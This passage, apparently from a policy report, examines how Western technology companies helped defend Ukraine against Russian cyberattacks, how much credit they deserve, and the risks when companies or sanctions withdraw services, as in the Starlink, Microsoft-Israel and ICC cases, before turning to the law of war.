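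Coordination caused the most trouble. Ukrainian officials facing an urgent threat would send the same request to several companies and hope that one replied. Two companies might then prepare the same help, and Ukraine would use only one's. Firms without contacts often didn't know which office to call. Dozens of company representatives also told Schroeder that they couldn't clearly tell whether their help had worked. Without that information, a company doesn't know whether its engineers should continue or do something else.

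Executives also worried about Russian retaliation. Russian hackers were already attacking many of the large companies every day, so further attacks on their networks would not have been a new danger. Sending employees to Ukraine or building equipment there was much riskier, and some companies dropped projects that required it. Companies also asked Western governments to clarify when a civilian service might become a military target under the laws of war.

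Before the war, some companies stayed out of Ukraine because of corruption. Ukraine had been moving public purchasing to ProZorro, an open online system, since activists started the project in 2014, and companies that had stayed away later began work there. The reforms didn't end corruption entirely. In November 2023, the government dismissed two senior cyber officials accused of embezzling $1.7 million through software purchases between 2020 and 2022.

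### How the arrangement had changed by 2026

Free help was difficult to sustain. Company representatives in the United States and Europe told Schroeder that they couldn't support Ukraine indefinitely without government money. Governments gradually took over more of the funding and coordination, mainly through two groups:

- The IT Coalition, which Estonia and Luxembourg lead, began in September 2023 and helps Ukraine's armed forces with computing, communications and cyber security. By May 2025 it had raised about €1.1 billion in money and equipment.
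- The Tallinn Mechanism began in December 2023 with 11 countries and covers civilian cyber defence. It had raised about $210 million by the end of 2024.

The United States was only an observer in the IT Coalition when Schroeder wrote in 2025, although most of the companies the coalition wanted to work with were American. Some companies still preferred to deal with Ukraine directly because they thought an intermediary would slow them down.

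The emergency has left Ukraine heavily dependent on those companies. NATO CCDCOE surveyed and interviewed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organizations in 2025 and found that more than 85% of the organizations relied heavily on US technology providers. The sample is small and may not represent the whole country, but technical experts said the dependence would be hard to reverse because switching providers would mean rebuilding much of their systems. An agency that chose a provider in a few days in 2022 can therefore be tied to it for years.

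Several organizations also didn't know whether subsidized services would continue after the war. If a provider starts charging the normal price, an agency that can't easily leave has little power to negotiate. In 2024 the government adopted rules to prevent such lock-in in new state systems, but agencies would still need money to rebuild old ones.

Most respondents still thought foreign clouds were worth the risk. One government official told the researchers that Ukraine was far more likely to lose data in the fighting than by storing it abroad. The state has since made some of its improvised wartime measures permanent. One resolution lets state registers stay in foreign data centres after the war, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. Chambers' *Peculiarities of cloud service operations in Ukraine* explains that another resolution, in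 February 2025, finally allowed cloud providers to register officially.

Ukrainian officials and technology companies still coordinate largely through personal contacts and messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. These channels are fast but can fail when someone changes jobs. A bill on public-private cooperation in cybersecurity reached parliament in October 2025. In June 2026 the cabinet approved a separate draft law on cloud services, according to SUD.UA's *The Cabinet of Ministers approved the draft law* (2026). The draft would define the parties to a cloud arrangement more clearly.

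## How much of Ukraine's resistance to cyberattack was due to the companies?

Technology companies probably reduced the damage that Russian hackers did in Ukraine, but the public evidence can't show by how much. Ukraine had also prepared for years, and Russia launched far fewer destructive attacks after the first weeks of the war.

Many observers had expected worse. The Atlantic Council (2025) notes that the US cyber agency feared a repeat of NotPetya, malware that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, which spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion in damage. Nothing on that scale followed the 2022 invasion.

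### The case for the companies

Microsoft made the boldest claim when it wrote in its June 2022 report that cyber defences in Ukraine had "proven stronger than offensive cyber capabilities" and compared its detection of malware to the radar that helped Britain fight off German bombers in 1940. Oleksandr Potii, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told Beecroft that foreign help had been vital. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said the defence as a whole, not just the companies' part in it, was arguably "the most effective defensive cyber activity in history". Microsoft sells security software, and Ukraine needed its donors to believe that their help was working, so both had reasons to describe the defence as a success.

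The best evidence that the companies helped is a failed attack on the electricity grid. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman 2022), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes how a Russian military intelligence unit cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. On 8 April 2022 the unit tried again with an improved version of its 2016 malware. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, said the unit meant to cut power to 1.5 to 2 million people. The security company ESET and Ukraine's state emergency response team detected the attack and stopped it while it was under way. Because the unit had succeeded twice before, better defence is the most likely reason it failed. But ESET and the state team share the credit, and nobody can say whether either could have stopped the attack alone.

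### Other reasons why the attacks did so little

More than a year and a half into the war, the US research organization CNA (2023) found no clear consensus among experts on how to assess the evidence. Some didn't accept that the attacks had failed. In April 2022, two NATO intelligence officials called cyber operations Russia's "biggest military success to date". Most analysts think the attacks had little impact, but they offer different explanations for why.

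| Explanation | What would support it | What the public record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies blocked the attacks | Protected organizations suffer less than similar unprotected ones | Convincing individual cases, but no such comparison |
| Ukraine had learned and invested since 2014 | Damage falls before the companies expand their help in 2022 | Three exceptionally damaging attacks from 2015 to 2017, then none comparable until the invasion |
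| US and allied teams removed intruders beforehand | Records of whom they found and what those hackers could have damaged | The US military sent teams, but their results are largely secret |
| Russia planned badly or in a hurry | Attacks start weakly and improve as the hackers catch up | Attacks peaked around the invasion and then declined |
| Missiles did the job better | Russia bombs targets that it could have hacked | Missiles caused far more damage to almost every kind of target |
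| The worst attacks stayed secret | Damaging attacks come to light much later | At least one attack on the power grid is missing from early counts |

Bateman uses public data from the first nine months of the war to rate the importance of 25 proposed explanations as high, moderate or low. He gives high ratings to the companies' security services, the move to the cloud and Starlink. He also rates highly the small size of Russia's hacking force and the structure of Ukraine's internet, which consists of many independent networks with no obvious choke point. He concludes that the outcome was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Even if several had been absent, Russian hacking might still have done little to help Russia's army.

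Ukraine's preparation is hard to separate from the companies' help. The United States expanded its support for Ukrainian cyber security from about 2017, and one of Ukraine's largest telecoms companies increased its security staff by about two-thirds between 2015 and 2022. Bateman doubts that years of attacks are enough to improve a country's defences, because state hackers elsewhere don't seem to become less effective against their usual targets. He gives more weight to the investment. Foreign security companies took part in that investment, so they deserve some of the credit for Ukraine's preparation.

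Before the invasion, US Cyber Command also sent specialists to Ukraine on "hunt forward" missions, in which they search a partner country's networks for intruders. If they removed a hacker in January, a company would have had no attack to block in February, and the public would probably never have heard about it.

Russia's destructive cyberattacks became less frequent as the war went on, which is evidence against the idea that its hackers simply needed more time to plan. Microsoft counted 22 organizations that faced destructive attacks in the first week of the war, about three a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. Hackers who had lacked time to prepare should have improved. Bateman thinks Russia's hackers ran short of tools. They introduced four new destructive programs in the first week and none between early April and late June.

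The number of organizations that hackers tried to damage fell by about 86%, from 22 to three. Microsoft's count included organizations where the hackers failed, so better blocking alone can't explain the drop. Microsoft could also see more of Ukraine's networks as ministries moved to the cloud, which makes it less likely that the company was missing attacks. But its work may have helped use up Russia's tools. Once a vendor can recognize a piece of malware, the attackers need a new version to attack that vendor's customers.

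Russia also had less need to hack once it was bombing. In the first four months it carried out 3,654 missile strikes and only about 50 destructive cyberattacks. In November 2022, President Zelensky said that recent Russian strikes had left 4.5 million people without power, more than twice as many as the failed April hack was meant to affect. But Russian hackers kept trying to disrupt the grid, so their commanders evidently still saw some value in it.

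Ukraine may have concealed attacks that succeeded. Bateman thinks it would have struggled to hide many attacks that seriously affected the battlefield, since researchers documented Russia's jamming of Ukrainian drones in detail despite wartime secrecy. His argument is weaker for spying, because spying causes no outage. In the first four months, Ukraine's cyber agency counted 242 operations to gather information and 56 that affected whether systems worked.

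The most useful new evidence would be a comparison of the damage the same malware did at organizations with up-to-date protection and at those without it. Researchers would have to account for other differences, because organizations that update their software probably also have better technicians and backups. Microsoft must have some of this information for the organizations that FoxBlade targeted, but its report doesn't make the comparison.

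### What the people involved said

Three studies draw on the views of people who had worked on the defence or followed it closely. Eight of the ten people Beecroft interviewed worked for companies. He reports repair work on a scale Ukraine could not have managed alone, but doesn't claim that this decided the outcome. He calls the strength of resistance only one of a range of factors.

*Private-public initiatives for cybersecurity* (Axon, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews and roundtables with 12 experts from companies, governments and think tanks in May and June 2023. The University of Oxford team interviewed ten experts for half an hour each and ran two roundtables of about three hours each. No Ukrainians took part, which the researchers acknowledge as a clear limitation.

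The Oxford participants thought help worked best when companies already knew Ukraine's networks and people there already trusted them. Some firms started work before signing contracts, so they could respond as fast as the attacks came. But some donated tools went unused or didn't work with Ukraine's systems, and Ukraine had too few skilled people to install everything. Many of its experts were penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and they had to learn to hunt for intruders in a live network.

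These findings are valuable for anyone planning similar aid, but they can't show how much the aid mattered. The researchers set out to find the factors behind "positive outcomes for Ukraine", so they assumed from the start that the defence had succeeded. Most participants had given or studied the aid rather than received it.

In NATO CCDCOE's 2025 survey and interviews in Ukraine, an overwhelming majority of respondents said that international partnerships had significantly improved their cyber defence, mainly through technology, training and information about attackers' methods. Their praise carries some weight because they could answer anonymously and did complain about dependence on foreign vendors and temporary grants. But the partnerships included governments as well as companies, and the study didn't measure how many attacks either had stopped.

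### What Microsoft counted and what it claimed

Microsoft's reports are the main public record of the early attacks. The April 2022 report *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* described Russia's campaign as "destructive and relentless". It counted more than 237 operations by at least six Russia-aligned groups, according to The Moscow Times (2022). Nearly half of the destructive attacks targeted critical infrastructure, according to Bajak's *Russian hackers were preparing for cyberattack on Ukraine as early as March* (2022).

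Such totals measure how active the hackers were, not how much harm they did. They also depend on whether attacks or targeted organizations are counted. In the week when Microsoft counted 22 organizations under destructive attack, the security company Mandiant counted five attacks, because a single attack can hit several organizations.

In its June report, Microsoft said that defences had withstood attacks "far more often than they have failed", but it gave no success rate for Ukraine. It reported that 29% of Russian intrusions had succeeded, but in a chapter about spying on 128 organizations outside Ukraine. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts question Microsoft’s Ukraine report* wrongly applies that number to Ukraine. In the same article, Michael van Landingham, a former CIA analyst, reasonably asks what Microsoft couldn't see. Microsoft said that its figures probably understated Russia's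 success, since most of the victims ran their own servers, where it has less visibility.

CyberScoop spoke to a dozen experts who criticized the June report, mostly for its claim that Russia had coordinated cyberattacks with military strikes. Microsoft wrote that Russia "combined cyber and conventional weapons" against a nuclear power plant. Its evidence was that Russian hackers were moving between computers on the nuclear company's network on 2 March 2022 and troops attacked the plant the next day. Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University objected that this didn't amount to using a weapon, and that the network belonged to the company and not specifically to the plant. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, a Microsoft competitor, thought Microsoft was giving the Russian military too much credit for organization. Microsoft stood by its findings and said it had written for a broad audience.

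Bateman looked at Microsoft's other examples. The best one is from Dnipro, where hackers launched a destructive attack on a government agency on 11 March, the day of the first major strikes on the city. Microsoft said the strikes hit government buildings, but Ukraine's emergency service reported that they landed near a preschool and an apartment building and hit a shoe factory. Bateman still considers the timing strong evidence of coordination. He doubts the coordination helped Russia much, because Russia lacked the forces to follow up with an assault on the city.

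Tom Burt of Microsoft also called the cyberattacks "strongly correlated" with military operations, as quoted in ABC17 News' *Russian hacking in Ukraine has been extensive and intertwined with military operations*. Microsoft had compared hacking and fighting province by province. Bateman found that the two matched, both high or both low, in 15 provinces and didn't match in nine. On the rough assumption that each province had an even chance of matching, 15 or more matches would occur by luck about 15% of the time, so the pattern is weak evidence even of a correlation. A real correlation wouldn't prove coordination either, because hackers and generals may both concentrate on important cities.

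The dispute affects how much credit the companies deserve. If Russia timed its cyberattacks skilfully and they still achieved little, the defenders held off a capable opponent. If its hackers and troops mostly worked separately, the attacks failed partly because Russia didn't coordinate them well.

### The attacks that got through

About an hour before the invasion, Russian military intelligence hacked Viasat, an American satellite internet company whose customers included Ukraine's army and police. The hackers broke into the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost internet service. Some modems came back quickly, but others were still offline more than two weeks later, and Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacements.

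The hack's effect on Ukraine's army remains uncertain. Zhora first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications" but later said the military had lost only a backup. Officers defending Kyiv remembered losing contact with front-line soldiers, which they blamed on jamming. Bateman finds it plausible that the hack made their problems worse.

An antivirus update for office computers couldn't have protected Viasat's modems. The attack did so much damage because one company could send commands to all those modems from a central system, much as Microsoft could send an update to computers across Ukraine. Central control lets a defender reach many machines quickly, but an attacker who captures it can do the same. SpaceX supplied part of the remedy when its Starlink terminals began arriving in Ukraine four days later.

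In March 2022 an attack on Ukrtelecom, Ukraine's largest landline provider, led to an 85% loss of connectivity. The company itself had cut off most customers to keep the network running for the military and critical infrastructure, and it largely restored service by the next day.

Lawfare's *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* lists four exceptions to the generally low impact of cyberattacks in the war: the attacks on Viasat and Ukrtelecom, the sabotage of the power grid in September 2022, and the "catastrophic" outage at Kyivstar, a mobile phone operator, in December 2023. Bateman, writing three months after the grid sabotage, knew of no power cut caused by hackers, so early accounts of the war may have missed important attacks.

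The Kyivstar attack is a problem for the success story because it came almost two years into the war, when the companies had had plenty of time to strengthen Ukraine's defences. In November 2022, Beecroft had warned that Russia might do more harm after taking the many months needed to prepare a complex operation. The attack fits his warning, though its date alone doesn't show how long the hackers prepared.

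Official statistics for the same year are more encouraging. Axon and colleagues cite a Ukrainian official who counted 2,194 cyber incidents in 2022, 1,048 of them major or critical, and 2,554 in 2023, 367 of them serious. Serious incidents fell by about 65% even as the total rose. Better defence could explain this, but so could less skilful attacks. The count also gives a catastrophic outage the same weight as any other serious incident.

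### Could other countries expect the same?

A country with fewer trained people would probably get less from the same help, since even Ukraine, with its large IT workforce, couldn't use everything it received. Automatic antivirus updates are a partial exception because they need little local work if the software is current. Moving government data abroad takes more preparation, and some countries would first have to change their laws, as Ukraine did.

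Microsoft's June report gives Estonia as an encouraging example and points out that the country had adopted cloud services. Microsoft had detected no Russian intrusions there since the war began, while Latvia and Lithuania together accounted for 14% of those it detected outside Ukraine. But a comparison of three countries can't separate the effect of the cloud from Estonia's other defences or Russia's choice of targets. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in crediting the cloud, because it sells cloud services.

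The Oxford researchers think the lack of advanced, targeted attacks early in the war also gave Ukraine time to strengthen its defences with foreign help. Another attacker might save its best tools for the first day and keep producing more.

The companies' sympathy for Ukraine may be harder to reproduce elsewhere than their technology. A technology executive told Schroeder that Ukraine was "the easiest of all scenarios" in which a company might decide to help. Bateman asks whether Western companies would be as willing to defend Taiwan against China, where their commercial and political stakes could be very different. He also asks whether they would be physically able to. Taiwan is an island, so equipment could not arrive overland the way Amazon's storage devices and Cisco's switches reached Ukraine from Poland.

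Governments can arrange some help in advance so that they depend less on companies' views of a war. The European Union is setting up a Cyber Reserve of contracted private security providers that it can send when a country's own resources run out. According to NATO CCDCOE, Ukraine has begun the process of joining. A contract gives a company a reason to help even when the cause is unpopular with its staff or customers, but it can't replace the years some firms had already spent learning Ukraine's networks.

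## What happens when a company refuses, limits or withdraws its help?

A company's executives may decide to refuse or withdraw a service, or government sanctions may leave them little choice. In either case, the customer may find out during a military operation or an ordinary working day and have nobody to appeal to.

### The night Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea

By September 2022 Ukrainian troops relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites for communications at the front. That month Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with drones carrying explosives. The drones needed Starlink, but its coverage stopped short of the Crimean coast. Ukrainian officials asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, to extend the coverage, but he refused.

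The version of this story that first became famous came from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, which said Musk had secretly told his engineers that night to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast. Musk denied it, and Isaacson withdrew the claim. In a correction quoted by KTVZ, Isaacson explained that the policy of not providing coverage there was already in place, that the Ukrainians hadn't known about it, and that Musk had "simply reaffirmed" it. According to the Washington Post's correction, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, Musk had disabled coverage there before the attack began. Musk says SpaceX had never activated it. In both accounts, the area already had no coverage when the Ukrainians called.

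Musk said he refused because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023) and because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Days later he added that US sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from switching on the service without the government's approval. Snopes (2023) asked the US Treasury whether this was true and had received no answer when it published.

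If Musk was right about the sanctions, Washington had the final say. He said he would have obeyed a directive from President Biden, but none came. Ukraine's best hope that night was therefore to persuade the White House, which would have been hard in a few hours. If SpaceX had told Ukraine where coverage ended, Ukraine could have asked the White House weeks earlier.

### Who was paying, and what the contract changed

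SpaceX had no military contract when Musk refused. It was providing terminals to Ukraine for free, so Ukraine had no agreement it could enforce. By October 2022 Starlink's spending on Ukraine had reached about $80 million, according to *Ukraine one year on*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations think tank. The share SpaceX had paid itself is disputed, since Poland, the United States and Germany also donated terminals. Musk asked the Pentagon to take over the whole cost.

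In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. She didn't describe the steps, though SpaceX said they applied to drone attacks. That June the Pentagon confirmed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine but kept the terms secret, so outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX may still restrict coverage near the front.

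Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, said in September 2023 that the Crimea refusal raised the question of whether future military contracts should explicitly permit the military to use a product in war (Fortune, 2023).

### The reported shutdown around Kherson

Reuters reported a more serious allegation in July 2025, in an investigation reprinted in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order said that around 30 September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit targets.

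A Ukrainian military official told Reuters that an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed because of the outage. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and Kherson, so the outage didn't decide the campaign, but it may have let Russian soldiers escape. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, where nobody could tell them much. They couldn't be sure that SpaceX was responsible, because after the Viasat hack any outage might have been another Russian attack.

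SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error. A few months earlier, Musk had written that "we would never do such a thing". All three sources for the order are anonymous, but people who lost their connections near the front independently described an outage. The order's purpose is less certain than the outage. The sources believed Musk feared nuclear retaliation, a fear some senior US officials shared.

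If the report is right, the Kherson order was worse than the Crimea refusal, because Musk took the service away without warning from soldiers who were already using it in battle. Near Crimea, he declined to extend it to a new place.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's best-documented withdrawal followed a Guardian report on 6 August 2025 that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, Brad Smith told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and artificial intelligence services.

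Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, based the decision on terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. He said Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as invoices and emails, because the company doesn't open customers' files in this kind of investigation. This protects customers' privacy but means Microsoft might never have learned of the surveillance without the Guardian's sources, as Smith more or less acknowledged.

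Employees had been protesting for months against the company's work for Israel, and The New Arab reports that a dozen were fired or arrested after protests. Smith didn't say the protests influenced him, but he addressed the announcement to employees and wrote that he knew many of them cared about the subject.

The Israeli unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft therefore seems to have cut off the storage weeks after the recordings had left, so its decision probably did little to stop the surveillance, though it kept Microsoft out of it.

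Smith told staff that Microsoft would go on protecting Israel and other countries in the Middle East from hackers. The company was able to object to one use of its services without withdrawing cyber defence from a whole country because it sells storage, AI and security separately.

In 2026 Microsoft went further, removing the head of its Israeli subsidiary and temporarily putting Microsoft France in charge, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes cited in Windows Central's *"Unethical use of Azure" reportedly leads to firing of Microsoft Israel execs*. The subsidiary had reportedly not been fully open with investigators from headquarters.

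### When sanctions decide

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, because the court was investigating Americans and citizens of US allies, including Israel. US companies need a licence to provide services to a sanctioned person. By May, Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

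NL Times' *Microsoft's ICC email block triggers Dutch concerns over dependence on U.S. tech* (2025) describes his disconnection as Microsoft's decision, but Microsoft denied the allegations, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. Either way, the pressure came from Washington. Other sanctioned officials had similar trouble. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, lost bank cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada and began losing Amazon and Google services.

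On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that four licences allow some dealings to continue. The broadest covers the court's general operations and expires on 7 April 2027. Another covers cloud and software services, including email, web hosting and video calls. According to a State Department text in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), the government can adjust the broad licence depending on whether the court's member states address American concerns, and it can therefore use the court's ordinary business contracts to put pressure on those states.

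The International Criminal Court (ICC) had already prepared by moving from Microsoft's office programs to openDesk, a German package of open-source software. Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* relays a claim by the Russian state news agency TASS that Microsoft broke off the relationship. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) carries a Dutch news agency's report that the court itself stopped using Microsoft's software as a precaution. The Dutch version is more likely because it fits the court's earlier decision to switch.

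Sanctions can also disrupt service when neither the provider nor the customer is based in the jurisdiction that imposed them. On 22 July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, abruptly halted cloud services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Microsoft restored them by 30 July and said that European Union sanctions on Russia had caused the disruption, according to Mint's *A year after Nayara blip, Microsoft promises Indian clients full sovereign cloud*. Since Microsoft resumed service within eight days, the law may never have required a complete halt.

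Autistici/Inventati, a small Italian collective that hosted websites and email, fared worst. In August 2026 the US State Department declared it a terrorist organization, accusing it of running infrastructure for violent far-left groups. Although Italy doesn't classify it that way, the collective lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and its account at an Italian bank, and announced within days that it was closing. It had no chance to contest any of this before it lost its services, whereas a botnet operator whose domain Microsoft seizes can contest the case before a judge.

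### Why companies say no

Musk made the Starlink decisions largely alone, and the employees who carried out the Kherson order seem to have had no way to stop it. Microsoft made its Israeli decision through a review and published the grounds, though it was still judging its own customer. In the ICC and Nayara cases, governments set the limits and companies worked out how to comply.

Governments can forbid a company from serving someone, and companies usually obey quickly because the penalties are heavy. None of these cases involved a government ordering a company to provide a service it had refused. An independent defender is therefore freer to start helping than to keep helping against its government's wishes.

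Employees have influence partly because few people can do the work. Executives told Schroeder that much of the cyber aid to Ukraine depended on a small group of specialists, and that many people in the industry were reluctant to work with a government, especially a military. Sympathy for Ukraine overcame that reluctance for a while. In a less popular war, a company's best engineers might refuse to help even if the company wanted to.

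There is less evidence that companies refuse help to protect their business in a rival country. ECFR mentions commentators who thought Musk restricted Starlink's use with drones to protect Tesla, his car company, in China. That is possible, but nobody has produced a document or a witness to support it, and fear of nuclear escalation would also explain the decision. The motive would be easier to test in a conflict that directly involved China.

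### Would a duty to serve be better?

Critics object that a private person shouldn't be able to affect a war without answering to anyone. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords and a former Twitter board member, complained that Musk alone controls Starlink, "allowing his whims to dictate access to vital infrastructure". Musk reportedly ordered Starlink coverage cut during Ukraine's Kherson offensive. A general who did that to his own army would have to explain himself to his superiors, but Musk owed Ukraine no explanation and Ukrainian voters couldn't remove him.

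The United States also worries that a company it relies on could withdraw its help. SpaceX holds about $22 billion in federal contracts, and during a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He retracted the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt obliged to examine whether it counted as notice that he was ending the contract.

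Musk answers that the Ukrainian government isn't in charge of American companies. Smith argues more broadly that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Forcing companies to serve every government would also create serious problems. Microsoft would have had to keep storing the intercepted calls. Russia could have demanded the same protection as Ukraine in 2022, and a company that couldn't withdraw free aid would be less willing to offer it.

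This reply is a convincing defence of a company's right to refuse, but it doesn't justify stopping without warning. A narrower rule could let companies choose their customers but require them to disclose any limits in advance, give reasons, and allow time to move to another supplier. Under this rule, Musk could still have refused to support the attack on Sevastopol, but Ukraine would have known where coverage ended. Cutting off Kherson during an offensive would have broken the rule.

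Giving notice has drawbacks too. SpaceX would have to disclose its coverage limits privately, or Russia would learn where Ukrainian troops had no internet. A customer that is abusing a service could use the time to hide evidence or move its data, as the Israeli unit apparently did. So the rule would need an exception for serious abuse, and someone outside the company should check how the company uses it.

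### Which remedies would have helped?

A remedy that works against a supplier's change of mind may be useless against sanctions.

| Reason for losing service | Stronger contract | Second American supplier | American software run without a link to the vendor | Supplier outside the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An executive changes his mind | Helps, if it covers wartime use | Helps, if one exists | Helps with office software but not satellite internet | Helps, if one exists |
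| The supplier enforces its terms of use | Helps only if the customer negotiates the limits away | Helps, if its terms are looser | Makes it harder for the vendor to cut off the customer | Helps, if its terms are looser |
| The United States sanctions the customer | Doesn't override the law | Doesn't help | Buys time, though updates and support may stop | Helps only if the supplier doesn't fear US sanctions |

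**Contracts.** Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, wants contractual assurances that Musk won't cut off the US government. A contract can specify where a service must work and what the supplier owes if the service stops, but compensation would come too late to help soldiers who have lost their connection. Techzine argues that national security shouldn't depend on a supplier keeping its contractual promises about reliability.

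A contract can also remove limits on use that protect other people. Israel's Project Nimbus agreement with Google and Amazon reportedly permits unrestricted military use, though Google denies this. If the report is right, Israel has secured its supply of cloud services by making it harder for the companies to object to how it uses those services.

**Several suppliers.** A second supplier helps most when the two are likely to fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 5% chance of cutting off a customer in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that both do so is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. If the cause is a US sanctions order that binds them both, the chance of losing both is close to 5%, and the second supplier adds almost no protection. Cybernews reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, so many European customers with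 two suppliers probably have this problem. They also have to pay for two systems and train staff on both.

**Sovereign clouds** are cloud services designed to give a customer or its government more control over data and operations. Microsoft has been selling more of them since the disputes of 2025. ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* reports that customers can now run versions of Azure and Microsoft 365 on their own hardware without a connection to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft promises to support the main server programs until at least 2035. Stanciuc's *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (2026) reports that in Europe Microsoft is also letting an EU partner oversee its engineers' access.

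Some of these features do more to keep data confidential than to keep the service running. A customer that holds its own encryption keys can stop Microsoft from reading its data, but Microsoft can still switch off a server in its own data centre. Puneet Chandok, Microsoft's president for South Asia, told Mint that Indian customers would have "full sovereign control" and that foreign directives wouldn't interrupt their service. Microsoft remains subject to American and European law, so nobody will know whether it can keep that promise until a government tests it.

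Running the software offline protects better against a sudden shutdown, but it weakens cyber defence. An offline system sends Microsoft no telemetry and can't download new malware signatures automatically. Technicians have to load updates manually, and a government in a dispute with the US government might not get any.

**Local suppliers.** In May 2026 the Dutch government blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which hosts infrastructure for DigiD, the login that Dutch people use for tax, pension and medical records. Jones Day's *Dutch Government Blocks U.S. Acquisition of Cloud Provider* (2026) describes the decision as a sign of European concern about control over important data. Experts had warned that American ownership would bring the data under the Cloud Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American-owned companies even when it is stored in Europe. Solvinity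 has appealed, according to Dutch News' *Solvinity appeals against Dutch government’s ban on US takeover* (2026). When a government imposes a ban like this, the company's owners lose a sale, and investors may become wary of other European cloud companies.

It also leaves most of the dependence in place. A broadcaster estimated that about two-thirds of the Dutch government's information technology comes from US companies, according to World Trade Scanner's *Netherlands Blocks Acquisition of Local Company on Data Secrecy Concerns*.

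European suppliers can also fear American sanctions. *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site CNews, reports that the Dutch cloud provider ProcoliX has declined new contracts with the ICC for that reason, and that 28 companies have asked the Dutch authorities to protect firms that serve the court. The article relies on a diplomatic source quoted by TASS, so these claims need confirmation, but they are plausible given how quickly an Italian bank dropped Autistici/Inventati.

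The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. According to IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026), the law probably would not keep banks working with the International Criminal Court, because they fear American penalties in the billions more than a European fine. A promise from European governments to cover a supplier's losses might work better, but it could become very expensive if the supplier lost its American business.

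Switching software can be fairly cheap for a small organization. CNews reports that the ICC has set aside more than €1 million for 2027 to keep its systems running and finish leaving American services, plus €140,000 for consultants. That is about €1,270 or more for each of its roughly 900 employees, not counting the time they spend learning new programs. A ministry with decades of specialized software would pay far more. It could first keep a tested offline copy of its essential records and communications, and leave the rest connected to the companies that can defend it.

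## What does international law say about a company that defends a country at war?

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, normally forbids armies from attacking a company's staff or data centres. Either can lose that protection by helping one side's military, even if the help is purely defensive. The company's home government usually bears no legal responsibility for help the company gives on its own initiative.

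International law divides people into combatants, who are mainly members of the armed forces, and civilians, who are everybody else. An army may attack enemy combatants at almost any time, but it may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also divides objects into military objectives, which an army may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. A Microsoft engineer is therefore a civilian, and an Amazon data centre is a civilian object unless its use turns it into a military objective. An army can't declare a whole company a target, because it has to justify an attack on each building or server.

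### When an engineer can become a target

No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, consulted experts for six years and published its guidance in 2009. Under the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, an act has to meet three conditions before a civilian loses protection:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to hurt an army's operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
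- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one side in the war by harming the other.

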